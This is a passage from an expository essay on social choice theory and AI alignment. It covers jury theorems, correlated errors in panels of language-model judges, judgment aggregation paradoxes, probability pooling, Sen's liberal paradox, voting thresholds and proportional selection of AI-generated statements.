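| 11 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

To see why size helps, suppose two people join a group. They can change the result only if the old majority led by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. With one original voter and p = 0.6, the newcomers correct an error with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and introduce one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096, so accuracy rises by 0.048. By the same comparison, adding people to a group of any size raises accuracy if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

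If both answers are equally likely beforehand, majority rule is also the most reliable of all rules under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a close vote is weak evidence even in a large group. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

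The size of the group doesn't appear in this formula, because votes on opposite sides cancel out. If p is 0.7, majorities of 2–0, 8–6 and 51–49 each have a 0.845 probability of being right.

### Whether both assumptions can hold

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that common causes also link people's votes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and sit in the same hot room. If a lying witness misleads one juror, the same testimony has probably misled others.

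Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this problem arises even if every juror is careful. If we consider a single trial with its evidence fixed, independence is plausible, because the remaining differences between jurors are private matters, such as how well each of them slept. But we can't know that the jurors are competent in this trial. An innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer, in which case most jurors will get it wrong. To find out whether the evidence is misleading, we would already need to know the correct verdict.

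If we instead consider trials in general, competence is now plausible, because misleading evidence is the exception, and people who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their answers. But independence fails. If we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the next voter is probably wrong too.

The effect is much greater in large groups than in small ones. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 in three quarters of cases and 0.3 in the remaining, misleading quarter, which averages 0.6 as before. Three voters reach the right verdict 64% of the time, almost as often as if they were independent. But 101 voters reach it only 75% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent. Adding more voters can't raise that figure, because a large majority is wrong in the misleading cases.

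The encyclopedia describes a revised theorem that fits this example. It assumes that people's judgments are independent only once their common causes are held fixed, and that the probability of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their circumstances limit how reliable they can become. This seems a much more believable argument for large groups than Condorcet's, which implies that a big enough electorate is practically infallible.

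All these theorems also assume that there is a correct answer, which may be a moral one or may depend on a standard society settled before the vote. But we have no agreed list of moral questions with known answers that we could use to test voters' competence, so the theorems give us little reason to trust a majority on whether eating meat is wrong.

### Whether diverse groups beat able ones

If shared errors limit what a group can achieve, choosing members who think differently from one another may help. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals.

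In their simulation, problem solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher number. Members of a group took turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than the ten who had done best alone, because the best solvers tended to have similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

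Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that some solver in the population can improve on any solution except the best one. Under that assumption, a large enough random group will almost certainly find the best solution, whereas a group of top performers drawn from a very large population may consist of identical solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion, and that the theorem doesn't support broad claims for diversity. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues later varied the simulation and found that groups of the best performers often did better when the numbers were less random, so that skill at one problem carried over to similar ones. Hong and Page's work still gives a good reason not to fill a team with people who fail in the same way, but it doesn't show that diversity generally matters more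 than ability. Their solvers also all agree on which solution is better, so the result doesn't apply to people with different values.

### Panels of AI models

Developers can now poll several language models cheaply and take the majority answer, for example to check facts or to judge which of two replies is better. This helps more when the models make different mistakes.

The evidence suggests that large language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

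Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent voters a panel is worth. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel has

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

effective votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

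Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, although people disagree on many of the questions. That could exaggerate the problem. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test, with answers fixed in advance, in which models had to pick the better of two replies.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which reply is better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. On a second dataset, the larger panel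 did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding weaker judges makes errors more independent but lowers average accuracy, so it can make the majority either more or less accurate.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated the error that remains however large a panel becomes. Suppose voters are equally accurate and the correlation between their underlying assessments is ρ. An infinitely large majority is then wrong with probability

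Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In tests with 28 models, ρ averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families. If each voter is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helped even less, because its answers were almost perfectly correlated.

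A vote among language models cannot produce the right answer if none of them gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. A majority vote can also be wrong when some models answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

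A developer can find the best model, or measure how often models make the same errors, only by testing them on questions with known answers. Those tests may be a poor guide to how models do on questions nobody can answer, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Majority rule may also be the wrong threshold. If approving a dangerous reply is much worse than rejecting a safe one, a panel should require more than a simple majority for approval. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing thresholds according to how harmful each kind of mistake is reduced losses by 13% compared with majority rule. Also accounting for correlated errors increased the reduction to 16%.

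### When a majority contradicts itself

Groups often have to judge several connected statements, and the majority's judgments may then be inconsistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this *doctrinal paradox* in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
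| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority denies that the defendant is liable. Raters could produce the same pattern if they judged whether a reply is accurate, whether it is harmless, and whether it is acceptable, where "acceptable" means both accurate and harmless.

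The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people judges two statements, P and Q, and also whether both are true. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
- It always gives complete and consistent collective judgments.
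- It treats people alike.
- It decides each statement only by people's judgments on that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

The proof uses the table, where two judges accept P (there was a contract), two accept Q (he broke it), and two accept "P and Q are not both true". Because these three statements have equal support, the last two conditions require the rule to accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the rule must then accept that P is false, that Q is false and that both are true.

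We can extend this to any larger odd group by adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements. If half the judges in an even group accept P, then P and its negation have equal support, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

The usual solutions give up the last condition. In a *premise-based* procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the verdict is derived from those votes, so this court finds the defendant liable. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, the judges vote only on liability and find him not liable, but the court then has no collective reasons for its verdict. A *distance-based* procedure chooses the consistent set of judgments that disagrees least with the judges' own, much as Kemeny's rule does for rankings.

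With these three judges, the distance-based procedure produces a tie. Finding the defendant liable involves four disagreements, but so does finding a contract but no breach, or a breach but no contract. With seven judges, the procedure can select a single outcome. Suppose three judges accept the contract, the breach and liability, two accept only the contract, and two accept only the breach. A majority of 5 to 2 accepts each premise, but a majority of 4 to 3 rejects liability. Finding the defendant liable now involves 8 disagreements and the next best verdict involves 10, so the procedure finds the defendant liable, overriding the narrowest of the three majorities.

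The jury theorem strongly supports the premise-based procedure when the aim is to find the truth. Suppose 101 judges are each right about each premise with probability 0.6, independently, and both premises are true. Majorities will accept both premises with probability 0.98², or about 96%. But each judge accepts both premises with probability only 0.36, which is below one half, so a direct vote on liability is extremely unlikely to produce a majority for it.

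The conclusion-based procedure can do better when the defendant isn't liable. With three such judges and only one true premise, it is right about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the premise-based procedure. It does better because it makes liability hard to establish, which may suit a criminal court that especially wants to avoid convicting innocent people.

The premise-based procedure also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 2, who thinks the defendant isn't liable, could get that verdict by denying that there was a contract. Someone also has to decide which statements count as premises, and that person gains some of the power of a chair who sets an agenda.

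### Combining probabilities

People can also report how confident they are as probabilities. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of these probabilities. *Geometric pooling* raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. The weights add up to 1 in both methods.

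Suppose Hana and Ivo have equal weight and are estimating whether a new version of the assistant has no fault, a minor fault or a serious one:

| | No fault | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ivo | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric pool | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Linear pooling satisfies *event-wise independence*, meaning that the group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, but geometric pooling doesn't. Hana and Ivo both think there is a 50% chance of no fault, but the geometric pool gives 56% because they disagree about which fault is more likely.

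The advantage of geometric pooling, by contrast, is that the group gets the same answer whether it updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose Hana thinks a feature is safe with probability 80% and Ivo with probability 20%. Both methods give 50%. Hana and Ivo then see a test result that is four times as likely if the feature is safe. If the group updates its pooled 50%, it gets 80%. If Hana and Ivo update separately, they get 94% and 50%. The geometric pool of these is again 80%, but their average is 72%.

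This works because evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, 4 in this case. Geometric pooling multiplies the group's odds by that factor too, if the weights add up to 1. So a group that expects to learn more before it decides has a good reason to use geometric pooling. One drawback is that anyone who gives an outcome a probability of zero rules it out for the whole group.

Neither method accounts for whether people have the same evidence. If Hana and Ivo both say 70%, both pools give 70%. That is sensible if they read the same report. But if each started from 50% and then saw independent evidence, the right answer is 84.5%, the same as for a 2–0 vote when p is 0.7.

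AI forecasts are probably closer to the first case. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions with known outcomes. This figure overstates how alike the models are, because any two forecasters who say 60% will both be too high if the event doesn't happen. But treating agreement among three such models as three separate pieces of evidence would still be unwise.

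### Agreeing because of incompatible beliefs

Many decisions depend on both facts and values, and then even a unanimous preference can be misleading. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated this in 2004 with two men who are considering a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so he expects to gain

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

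Both men therefore want to fight, and the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer the duel. But fighting is worthwhile for a man only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%, and they can't both have such a chance. One of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, so their expected gains would add up to −4 under any probability they agreed on. This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts.

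The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general. Suppose each person maximizes expected utility using their own beliefs and values, and the group must do the same with beliefs and values of its own while respecting unanimous preferences. If people's beliefs and values vary enough, the group can do this only by adopting a single person's beliefs and values.

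The duel shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimous preferences leads the group to add up people's expected utilities. With equal weights, each man's utility then counts for 0.85 in the outcome where he wins and 0.15 in the outcome where he loses. In effect, the group cares mostly about whichever man wins. But a group that maximizes expected utility needs one set of values that stays the same whoever wins. It can have one here only if the men have the same beliefs or the same values, or if one of them has no weight.

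Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that a group that maximizes expected utility must then combine beliefs and values separately, using a weighted average of people's probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities. In the duel example, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning and an expected loss of 2, so the group rejects the duel.

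One objection is that this overrules both men about their own lives. The objection has some force if they know about each other's confidence and still want to fight. It has much less force when a planner is choosing a policy for many people, since it would be strange to justify the policy by expectations that can't all be correct.

People can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose a machine's fault lies in part a, b or c, each equally likely at first. If the machine is repaired, everyone gains 3 units if the fault is in a or b and loses 2 if it is in c. Hana has ruled out a, and Ivo has ruled out b. Both now think the repair has a 50% chance of working and an expected gain of 0.5. If they shared their evidence, they would know that the fault is in c and that the repair will fail. Mongin later used cases of this kind to argue that even unanimity based on shared probabilities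 can be spurious. People should therefore share their evidence where they can, and pool their probabilities only if they still disagree.

The same thing could happen with the shared assistant. Two camps might both want it to give verdicts on eating meat because each is sure the assistant will agree with it. Asking everyone which policy they prefer would hide the fact that the camps expect opposite verdicts. The group could instead ask each person how much they would gain or lose from either verdict, and the developer could test which one the assistant gives.

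In other questions, facts and values are harder to separate. People who disagree about whether a reply is harmful may disagree about what it will cause, how bad that would be, or both. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which, and a training method that treats all disagreement between raters as noise around one correct answer will count a difference in values as a mistake.

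## Rights, vetoes and constitutional rules as limits on aggregation

A group shouldn't vote on every difference in values. If 60 of the 100 people dislike the books Hana reads at home, most of us would say her reading is none of their business. Yet majority rule would let them stop her, and a rule that adds up utilities might too. A group can guard against this by giving individuals rights, by requiring more than a simple majority, or by agreeing in advance on what a majority may decide.

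### Sen's liberal paradox

Even modest rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. Sen (1970) showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with an example about one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which either a prude reads, a lewd man reads, or nobody reads.

The prude ranks these c, a, b. He would prefer that nobody read the book, but he thinks it would do less harm if he read it than if the lewd man did. The lewd man ranks them a, b, c. He would enjoy reading the book, but according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), he would get even more enjoyment from corrupting the prude.

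Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Options a and c differ only in whether the prude reads it, and he prefers not to, so the group must rank c above a. Options b and c differ only in whether the lewd man reads it, and he wants to, so the group must rank b above c. But both men prefer a to b, so under the Pareto condition the group must also rank a above b. The collective preference is therefore a cycle, with a above b, b above c, and c above a.

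Sen's condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each be decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives. He proved that no rule can meet this condition and the Pareto condition for every profile and always leave some alternative unbeaten. If two people's pairs share one alternative, we can build a cycle like the one about the book. If the pairs have nothing in common, suppose Hana is decisive over w and x, and Ivo over y and z. Let her prefer w to x, let him prefer y to z, and let everyone prefer x to y and z to w. The group must then rank w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. (If both people have the same pair, they conflict as soon as they disagree.)

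The usual ways around Arrow's theorem don't help here. The proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it assumes only acyclicity. Comparing people's utilities doesn't help either, because both conditions apply however much anyone gains or loses.

A different account of freedom may not avoid Sen's paradox either. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that this requirement is formally very similar to Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox.

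### Four replies

| Reply | Who reads the book | What the reply gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the Pareto condition | The lewd man | An outcome both men prefer |
| Let people waive rights by contract | The prude | His freedom to leave the book unread |
| Treat rights as limits on what the group may choose | The lewd man | An outcome both men prefer |
| Treat rights as permitted actions | It depends on who acts first | Any guarantee about the outcome |

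Julian Blau showed in 1975 that with two people, the conflict arises only if both are *meddlesome*, meaning that each cares more about the other's private choice than about his own. Sen himself preferred to limit the Pareto condition. He argued in 1976 that someone who respects other people's rights may not want all his preferences to count. If the lewd man asks the group to ignore his wish that the prude read the book, the Pareto condition no longer puts a above b, and the ranking is b, c, a. If neither man withdraws a preference in this way, the cycle remains. Sen's approach resembles Dworkin's proposal to disregard external preferences, except that people withdraw their own.

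Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. If the prude exercises his right not to read the book, the lewd man will read it, which is the prude's worst outcome. So the prude has a reason to promise to read it himself, and the lewd man will accept. But once the prude has the book, he would still rather not read it. Sen objected that enforcing the promise would mean checking what the prude reads in private, which is at odds with protecting liberty. A contract removes the conflict if people want to trade their rights and can trust each other, but the conflict returns if someone has to enforce the contract.

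The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercise their rights first, and the group then chooses among the remaining alternatives. He denied that a right is a power over the collective ranking. If the prude refuses the book, a is ruled out, and if the lewd man takes it, c is ruled out too. Only b remains, so there is no cycle. Both men would still prefer a to b, but Nozick didn't think a shared preference entitles a group to override anyone's rights.

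Treating rights as power over the social ranking can produce a cycle even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Hana and Ivo each choose a blue or a white shirt. She wants to match him, and he wants to differ from her. In every combination, one of them would prefer to have chosen the other color. If each person's preference settles the social ranking of any two combinations that differ only in that person's shirt, the four combinations form a cycle.

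Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that a right to choose between a white shirt and a blue one is simply permission to wear either. If Hana wants to match Ivo but wears blue while he wears white, she may regret her choice, but nobody has violated her right. They described rights as a *game form*, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions.

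This removes the contradiction, but the outcome now depends on the details of the game. Suppose the prude gets the first chance to take the book. He knows that the lewd man will take it if he doesn't, so he reads it. If the lewd man gets the first chance, he takes it, because he knows that the prude would leave it unread. Each man is free to refuse the book in both games, but the first leads to a and the second to b, so whoever designs the game influences the outcome.

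Reddy, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, compares two applications to AI. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2024) suggest that AI systems should follow shared values where society broadly agrees and fall back on fundamental rights where it doesn't. Abhilash Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue against aligning one model with everyone, and recommends smaller models for groups of similar users. But Sen's theorem shows only that rights conflict with the Pareto condition for some preference profiles. If Hana and Ivo can each choose how an assistant talks to them, a conflict arises only if both care more about the other's conversations than about their own.

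### The price of unanimity

A right protects a person on particular matters, while a *veto* lets a person block a proposal on any matter. A unanimity rule gives everyone a veto.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock weighed the cost of being outvoted against the cost of reaching agreement. The first falls as a group requires more votes to pass a proposal. The second rises, especially near unanimity, because the last few people can hold out for concessions. Suppose that when 100 people require k votes, each expects to lose 100 − k units from being outvoted and 500/(101 − k) units from bargaining:

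| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| 67 | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| 79 | 21 | 23 | 44 |
| 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The best requirement here is 79 votes. If being outvoted did twice as much harm, it would be 85. If being outvoted did a tenth as much harm, the best requirement would be 30, although two groups of 30 could then pass contradictory proposals. Simple majority has no special status in this theory.

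In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae gave an argument for simple majority rule. Suppose people don't know how they will vote in future, and everyone is equally likely to be on the losing side. Rae asked which rule gives them the best chance of getting their way, where a person loses if a proposal they oppose passes or one they support fails. Michael Taylor proved in the same year that simple majority does, because it always disappoints the smaller side, while any other threshold sometimes disappoints the larger one. If three people each favour a proposal with probability 1/2, independently, each of them loses 25% of the time under majority rule and 37.5% of the time under unanimity.

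The disagreement is largely about how bad it is when a proposal fails. Rae counted a blocked change as exactly as bad as an unwanted one, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's cost of being outvoted comes from unwanted decisions. We can compare these views by supposing that an unwanted change hurts each opponent w times as much as a blocked change hurts each supporter. Losses are then smallest if a proposal passes whenever the share of people supporting it exceeds

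w/(1 + w).

This gives a simple majority if w is 1, two thirds if w is 2, and nine tenths if w is 9. Thresholds above a simple majority favour the status quo, so they violate the neutrality condition in May's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be justified when there is good reason to favour one alternative, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

Without such a reason, it is hard to defend giving the status quo this advantage, because everyone has the same veto but it is much more useful to people who like the current policy. If the shared assistant already gives verdicts on moral questions (A), any one of A's 40 supporters can veto a change, even though the other 60 people rank A last. If it already declines to answer (C), any one of C's 35 supporters can do the same.

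Buchanan and Tullock replied that the winners from a change can compensate the losers. If a change gives 99 people 2 units each and takes 50 from one person, the 99 can pay him 50 and still gain 148 in total. But he can hold out for nearly all of their 198 units. Paying him also assumes that he was entitled to the current policy. Under a unanimity rule, a factory's neighbours might have to pay it to stop polluting their river, much as a party disadvantaged by an unfair disagreement point has to accept a worse bargain.

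Vetoes don't have to protect the status quo. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto*, in which each member suggests an option, the status quo is added to the list, and members take turns striking out one option each until only one remains. If the two men apply this to the three alternatives for the book, the prude strikes out b and the lewd man strikes out c, whoever goes first. That leaves a, which both prefer to b, but which requires the prude to read the book. Equal veto power therefore doesn't give people the control over their own lives that a right does.

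### Agreeing on the rules first

Buchanan and Tullock recommended near-unanimity for choosing the rules and lower thresholds for most decisions made under them. People who don't know which side they will be on in future votes have similar reasons for preferring one rule to another, so they may agree on a constitution even if they would never agree on a particular policy. Similarly, the US Congress passes ordinary laws by majority vote, but a constitutional amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block one.

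The argument is much weaker for people who can already predict that they will lose. If ten of the 100 users speak a language that the others don't, they know that a majority will rarely spend money on it. The status quo also regains its advantage over anyone who joins later, because they need near-unanimity to change rules they never accepted.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose principles for AI when they don't know their own position. Its five studies, with 2,508 participants, were based on a game in which an AI assistant helped players harvest trees. Participants chose whether the assistant would concentrate on players with the best land or those with the worst. Those who didn't know which land they would get chose to help the worst-off more often, mainly because they thought more about fairness. Not knowing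 their position made people more impartial, but that doesn't mean a diverse public would come close to unanimity.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that the main task is to find fair principles rather than true ones, meaning principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. He considers three ways to look for them: existing agreement on human rights, choices made without knowing one's own position, and social choice theory.

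In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system is aligned when it treats people's claims fairly. They reject two common goals for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to all of them. They think AI systems should instead follow principles that result from fair processes.

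This argument also counts against simply adding up preferences. In the earlier example, A had the highest total although 60 people got nothing from it. Telling the 60 that their losses were outweighed doesn't explain why adding was a fair way to treat them. A claim also needs a reason that others can assess. Hana has a strong claim to stop the assistant from revealing her medical records, but Ivo's dislike of what she reads gives him hardly any claim to control it.

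Claims can also differ in strength. The talk abstract *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on Broome's work to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery could do this by giving one claim twice the chance of success of another if it is twice as strong.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that a fair process is still an indirect form of aggregation. Someone has to make the moral choices about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. This seems right, but a process for choosing principles can at least let people make those choices in public.

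Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik give the example of an AI moderator that has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child but is also an important historical record. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who settle such conflicts in training data to judges, and argues that current methods give the annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny.

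Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would focus less on involving people in training and more on holding AI accountable to the people its decisions affect. They model this accountability on that of public health officials, who are unelected but work under democratic oversight and can give reasons that people can contest. This kind of oversight doesn't require everyone to agree on the principles, but someone must have the power to correct the system.

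### What each user can decide alone

A shared assistant doesn't need a collective answer to every question. If it can adapt to each user, 40 people can get its verdict on eating meat, 25 can get the main views, and 35 can have it decline to answer. Everyone then gets their first choice in their own conversations. The 21 people who wanted to stop others from hearing certain views lose only their say over other people's conversations.

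This works for choices that can vary between users and mainly affect the person who makes them, such as the tone or length of replies. Whether the assistant helps write malware could also vary between users, but that choice affects other people, so the group needs a common limit. The group also has to choose the default for users who never change their settings.

Baum and Slavkovik describe a way for an AI system to combine such limits with personal choice. The system first works out which options are permissible, then chooses among them. It may consider users' morally unimportant preferences only when making that choice. Like Nozick's view of rights, this keeps preferences from overriding the limits.

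Some choices are harder to classify as private because their effects add up. One user who asks the assistant never to challenge their opinions does little harm to anyone else, but public debate may suffer if millions do the same. If a simple majority could decide whether this is a private matter, it could remove the protection that rights are supposed to give against majorities. The group could instead require a larger majority to limit private choices, but personal control would then be the default, even where it harms other people.

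## Choosing several outputs so that each group is represented

Rights protect people only on particular matters. On everything else, a majority whose members always vote alike can win every time. Suppose the shared assistant will show three statements to anyone who asks about eating meat. Sixty of the 100 people approve every statement that it is wrong, and the other 40 approve every statement that it is fine. If the group picks the three statements with the most approvals, all three will be ones the 60 approve. The 40 would get none of the statements they approve even if the group picked 30.

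The group can avoid this by choosing a set that reflects both views, by having the assistant vary its answers, or by writing one answer that covers both.

### Rules for choosing a set

In 1895, the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed a rule now called *proportional approval voting*. Each person adds 1 point to a set's score for the first statement in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

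| Set | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a's | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Two a's, one b | 90 | 40 | **130** |
| One a, two b's | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Three b's | 0 | 73 | 73 |

A third a would add only 20 points, while a first b would add 40. With five statements, the rule picks three a's and two b's, exactly in proportion to the sizes of the groups.

*Justified representation* is a minimum standard for such rules. If n people choose k statements, a group of n/k people can claim one statement as its share. The standard therefore requires that whenever at least n/k people all approve some statement, at least one of them approves something in the chosen set. Here n/k is 33⅓, so choosing three a's would violate the standard, because none of the 40 would approve anything in the set. A stronger version, *extended justified representation*, gives larger groups larger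 claims. If at least 2n/k people agree on two statements, at least one of them must approve at least two in the set. The 60 would need 67 members to qualify, so even the stronger version allows either group to have the third statement.

Proportional approval voting meets both standards, but finding the best set is NP-hard. The *method of equal shares*, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, also meets both and is quick to compute. Each of the 100 people gets 3 credits, and each statement costs 100. A statement's supporters split its cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. At each step, the rule selects the statement that costs its supporters least per head. The 60 first buy an a for about 1.67 credits each, which leaves them 80 credits in total. The 40 then buy a b for 2.5 credits each.

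Neither group can afford a third statement. A common remedy is to raise everyone's budget until one of them can. At 3⅓ credits each, the 60 can pay for two a's, whereas the 40 would need 5 credits each to pay for two b's. The result is again two a's and one b.

This method meets the basic standard. If n/k people approve a statement but nothing in the chosen set, they haven't spent any credits. Together they hold exactly the price of a statement, so the rule would have added their statement to the set.

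On online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Rules for choosing a representative set of statements need to know who approves of which ones, but each participant sees only a small fraction of them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) identifies this as the main technical difficulty. The rules still seem useful on these platforms, because in tests on real Remesh discussions, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) found that requiring proportionality greatly improved representation, while the selected opinions still covered the range of views reasonably well.

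### Letting a language model write the statements

The best statement for a group may be one that none of its members wrote. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore treat every possible statement as an alternative. They use a language model to answer two kinds of query:

- A *discriminative query* predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number r, and produces the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

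Suppose the algorithm has to choose five statements to represent 100 people. It first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the set, removes the 20 people predicted to like it most, and repeats with the remaining 80.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents an equal number of people, and that there is no group of 20 or more who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but who each rate their assigned statement below it. To prove the second property, suppose such a group existed, and consider the first member whom the algorithm removed. The whole group was still present at that point, so there was a statement that at least 20 people would have rated at that level or higher. The algorithm must have found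 one at least as good, so the removed member rated their assigned statement at that level or higher, which is a contradiction.

This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, but the model must process information about everyone at once. If a query can include only an eighth of the participants, the algorithm may need exponentially many queries in the worst case. Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough if people's opinions have some structure, for instance if they vary along a few dimensions. The necessary sample size then doesn't depend on the number of participants.

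In August 2024, the researchers tested the method on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents wrote about their views at length and rated five example statements. The algorithm and GPT-4o produced five new statements from these answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 to 6. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. They did the same with five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt.

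| | Algorithm | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group preferring a statement from the other set, as defined above | 5 | 9 |

Both sets did well, and neither produced a complaint from a group of 20. But the researchers could check only for complaints based on the ten statements people had rated. The algorithm's advantage over a single prompt was small, and this was one trial on one topic.

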